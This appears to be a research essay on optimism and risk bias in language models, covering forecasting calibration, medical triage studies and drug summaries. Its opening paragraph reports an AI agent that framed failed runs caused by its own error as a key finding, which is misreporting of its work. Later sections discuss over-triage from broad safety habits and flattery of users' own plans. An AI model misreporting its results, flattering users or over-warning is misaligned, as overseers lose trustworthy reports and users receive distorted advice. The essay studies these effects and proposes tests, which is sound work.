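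One of Epoch's examples fits this explanation better than it fits positivity. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Its report was too negative about the models but made the experiment look more productive than it was. However, Astra may have misunderstood what went wrong.

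Researchers could test the two explanations by giving a model the records of a failed experiment and asking for a report. They would tell the model half the time that it had run the experiment itself, and otherwise that somebody else had. A generally positive model should soften both reports, while a model that had learned to make its work look finished should mainly soften the report on its own experiment. Researchers could also ask the model to look for bugs in sound code. A generally positive model should approve the code, but one that had learned to look productive might invent a bug.

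Base models usually can't carry out long tasks, but they may be able to write a report from records. Researchers could therefore run these tests on the base model and on checkpoints before and after each tuning stage. If softening increased during preference tuning, the cause would still be uncertain, because voters who can't check the work may also choose the report that looks finished. An increase in softened reports about other people's failures would be better evidence that the model had learned to favour good news.

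## Testing the link to understated risk

A chatbot can point out every flaw in a plan and still be too hopeful about what will happen. To test for this, researchers need forecasts of events whose outcomes they can check. They ask a model for the chances of good and bad outcomes, find out which ones happened, and calculate an error for each group:

error = average forecast – share of events that happened

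A model that understates risk will have a lower error for bad outcomes than for good ones.

### Ten forecasts about one company

Suppose three chatbots each make ten forecasts about the meal-kit company's first year. Five are about bad events, such as a supplier raising its prices, and five are about good ones, such as a favourable review in the local paper. Four of the five events in each group happen, so an accurate average forecast for each group is 80%.

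| Chatbot | Average forecast, bad events | Error | Average forecast, good events | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80% | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Understates risk | 60% | –20 | 80% | 0 |
| Underconfident | 60% | –20 | 60% | –20 |

An underconfident forecaster stays too close to 50% whatever the question is about. If we looked only at the bad events, the last two chatbots would seem equally optimistic. Subtracting the error for bad events from the error for good events gives 20 points for the chatbot that understates risk and zero for the underconfident one.

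The subtraction works only if good and bad events happen about equally often. If only one of the five good events had happened, the underconfident chatbot might have given them an average probability of 40%, an error of +20 points. The difference would then be 40 points, even though the chatbot has no preference for good outcomes. A real test also needs far more than ten events, because one more of the five bad events happening would change that group's error by 20 points.

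### Forecasting quarrels and refusals

Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, ran an early test of this kind. They gave models unfinished conversations from eight datasets, including disputes between Wikipedia editors, negotiations over camping supplies and appeals for charity. The models estimated the chance of an outcome that the researchers already knew, such as a personal attack or a donation. The table shows the errors in percentage points.

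| Model | Unhappy outcomes | All outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | –11 | –1.1 |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | –5.6 | –1.3 |
| Zephyr 7B | –10.6 | +1.8 |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | –0.4 | –2.7 |

A tendency to give low probabilities to everything can't easily explain GPT-4's error on unhappy outcomes. In two of the four datasets with such outcomes, the original question was about something good, such as a donation, and the researchers reversed it to study refusals. A model that gave too low a probability on every original question would have understated attacks but overstated refusals.

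The small average errors over all outcomes are less informative because they combine good outcomes, bad outcomes and others, such as who wins a court case. If a model overestimates donations and underestimates attacks, the two errors partly cancel. A separate figure for good outcomes would have made a better comparison.

The result also depends on how researchers obtain the forecast. When they used the probability that Llama-2-chat 70B gave to the word "yes", instead of the percentage it wrote, its error on unhappy outcomes changed from –5.6 to +3.6. But this method gave an error of –49.4 over all outcomes, so it was a poor way to get forecasts from the model.

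Sicilia and colleagues suggest that preference tuning might cause the bias, because the people who judge answers presumably find conflict undesirable. They didn't test this by comparing the models with their base versions. The smaller Llama model was also a tuned chat model but had almost no error on unhappy outcomes, which is a reason to doubt the explanation. Training Zephyr on real conversation outcomes changed its error from –10.6 to between +0.2 and +1.5, which shows that the bias can be corrected but doesn't establish its cause.

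### Accurate forecasters can still be biased

Models have become much better forecasters since 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result when comparing models with people chosen for their exceptional forecasting records.

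Nobody seems to have published these results separately for good and bad outcomes, and an overall score can hide a bias. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. If a forecaster with an average error of zero lowered every forecast of a bad outcome by ten percentage points, its score on those questions would worsen by only 0.01.

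Such a split wouldn't require any new forecasts. People who hadn't seen the forecasts could label each question's outcome as good, bad or neither, and researchers could calculate the bots' and the professionals' errors in each group. The professionals would be a useful human baseline, because people often overestimate the chance of good outcomes too.

Cho and Koshiyama's main score is a poor measure of optimism, but their separate averages for success and failure are more useful. GPT-5.4-mini's estimates averaged about 57% for success and about 56% for failure, both high. Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged about 43% for success and 49% for failure, which is slightly pessimistic. Cho and Koshiyama call Sonnet's failure estimates near-accurate because they are close to 50%, but the scenarios are invented, so nobody knows how often the plans in them would fail.

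### Urgent cases rated too mild

Medical triage means deciding how soon someone needs care. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the case requires, and over-triage means recommending more.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 variations. ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, and going to the emergency department. It recommended less urgent care than needed in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (51.6%), and more urgent care than needed in 83 of 128 responses to cases that needed only monitoring at home (64.8%).

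A tendency to reassure people could explain the missed emergencies but not the over-triage of mild cases. A tendency to avoid the ends of the scale, as some models do when they mark essays, would explain both. The emergency figure comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies in 128 responses to textbook cases such as stroke and anaphylaxis.

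The under-triage rate varies considerably with the answer format. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases, in one variation each, to six other models. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergency cases in 17% of responses. With a message written like a patient's, the rate was 50% when the models replied in their own words and 21% when they answered with a single letter. Every under-triaged free-text reply advised getting care the same day, which counted as "within 24–48 hours". That advice still understates an emergency, but by less than the score suggests.

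*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 527 clear cases and 12 models. Each model first chose an urgency level from a list. It then answered the same case in ordinary conversation, and a separate model judged how urgent the advice was. The table shows error rates averaged across the models.

| Format | Too urgent | Too mild |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a level | 17.9% | 11.5% |
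| Conversation | 4.7% | 23.8% |

All 12 models made fewer over-triage errors and more under-triage errors in conversation. For Claude Opus 4.7, under-triage rose from 7.1% to 25.6%. In emergencies, replies often began with milder advice, such as contacting a doctor, and only later listed the signs that call for emergency care.

The cases were the same in both formats, so the comparison is good evidence that conversation makes models' advice milder. It doesn't show that the models' internal estimate of the danger was lower. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of three small open models as they read patients' messages. A simple classifier could use this activity to tell emergencies from other cases almost perfectly, whichever answer format followed. A model can therefore carry information about the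 danger and still give advice that is too mild. Neither study compared tuned models with their base versions, so preference tuning is only one possible reason for the milder advice.

### Mild cases rated too urgent

The evidence from psychiatry points in the opposite direction. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, used 112 invented cases, divided equally among four levels of urgency. Of the chatbots' 786 errors, 763 (97.1%) overstated the urgency. The chatbots understated it in only 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%). On average, all 15 chatbots rated cases as too urgent. Avoiding the ends of the scale can't explain this imbalance, because it would have produced errors in both directions.

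Safety tuning is a plausible cause. Developers train models to warn about dangers, refuse some requests and refer people to professionals. A model that learns these habits too broadly will recommend urgent care for people who don't need it. The harm-averse survey answers in the study by Li, Wang and colleagues fit this explanation. But the psychiatric study didn't compare models before and after safety tuning, and prompting the chatbots for a triage decision may have made them more cautious.

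Some over-triage is also deliberate in medicine. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) points out that protocols for strokes and sepsis accept false alarms in order to miss fewer emergencies. If a missed emergency is r times as bad as an unnecessary hospital visit, the visit is worth recommending when:

chance of an emergency > 1 / (1 + r)

If r is 19, the threshold is 5%, and if r is 4, it is 20%. Two chatbots could both correctly estimate that a patient has a 10% chance of an emergency, yet the one with an r of 19 would send the patient to hospital and the one with an r of 4 wouldn't.

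Error rates in triage are evidence about the advice people receive, but only indirect evidence about whether a model understates or overstates danger. To separate the two, researchers could ask the model for both a recommendation and a probability of harm, then compare the probabilities with what happened to similar patients.

A model's stated confidence may help catch serious misses, though not reliably. In the psychiatric study, the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they under-triaged. *ELICITED* (2026) found that two newer models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, were less confident when they gave a very urgent patient a low priority. These two models also made fewer large under-triage errors than several models with downloadable weights.

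### Side effects left out of summaries

A summary can understate risk without making a forecast if it keeps a drug's benefits and drops its side effects. The evidence that language models do this is thin. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had three models write 1,800 summaries of clinical trials, and one person scored 51 of them. Those summaries averaged 2.71 out of 3 for balance between favourable and unfavourable findings. Williams takes this as a sign that the models tended to present results favourably, but a score so close to the maximum suggests that most of the summaries were balanced. The trial records given to the models also had no field for side effects, so a summary that left them out may have been faithful to its source.

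Chatbots leave out information about precautions. According to *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, Microsoft's Copilot gave a median of 61.1% of the relevant information about cancer drugs, and Google's Gemini gave 73.8%. Both gave their least complete answers when patients asked what precautions to take, although what they said was mostly accurate. A positive bias could cause such omissions, but so could the difficulty of answering a broad question briefly. Counting the benefits and harms included in each answer would help distinguish these explanations.

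The source may also be biased. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) notes that the abstracts of medical papers often exaggerate a treatment's benefits or play down its harms. A model that summarised such an abstract faithfully would understate the risk without adding any bias. Researchers should therefore compare summaries with the full trial results as well as with the abstract.

### Familiar dangers and the user's own plan

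The same chatbot could give too many warnings about well-known dangers and too few about the risks in a user's plan. Safety tuning probably has the most effect on prompts that resemble its training examples, such as questions about overdoses or chest pain. A request for feedback on a business plan may not resemble those examples, so a learned preference for encouragement could influence the response more.

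Suppose the meal-kit founder asks about two risks. The chatbot gives a 12% chance that a customer will get food poisoning, though this happens at only 2% of similar companies. It gives a 30% chance that the company will run out of cash, though 40% of similar companies do. The errors are +10 and –10 percentage points, so they average to zero even though both estimates mislead the founder. A calibration test should therefore report results separately for each kind of risk.

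Some medical results fit the first half of this explanation. When the psychiatric chatbots under-triaged an emergency, their responses often acknowledged that the patient was getting much worse but cited the absence of a familiar danger sign, such as active suicidal intent. ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies but missed others in which the danger lay in how the illness was developing. Its crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline, appeared for only four of 14 versions of cases involving suicidal thoughts. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did. But the banner may come from a separate filter, so it is weak evidence about the model.

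There is less evidence about reassurance. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health changed its advice in borderline cases more often when family or friends had played down the symptoms (13.3% of responses, compared with 3.3%). But only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Cho and Koshiyama tested whether two models gave different estimates when a plan belonged to "you" rather than to "a person" or "your friend", and found an effect of less than two points. However, their score depends only on the sum of the estimates for success and failure. If a model raised the user's chance of success by ten points and lowered the chance of failure by ten, the score would stay the same, even though this kind of change matters most.

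A better test would use real business plans from companies too obscure for a model to have read about, but where researchers know what happened to them. Researchers would present each plan as the user's own or as a stranger's, and ask checkpoints from just before and just after preference tuning for the chances of several good and bad outcomes. If forecasts of bad outcomes became too low for everybody's plans after tuning, then tuning would have made the model generally more optimistic. If they became too low only for the user's plans, flattery would be the more likely explanation.
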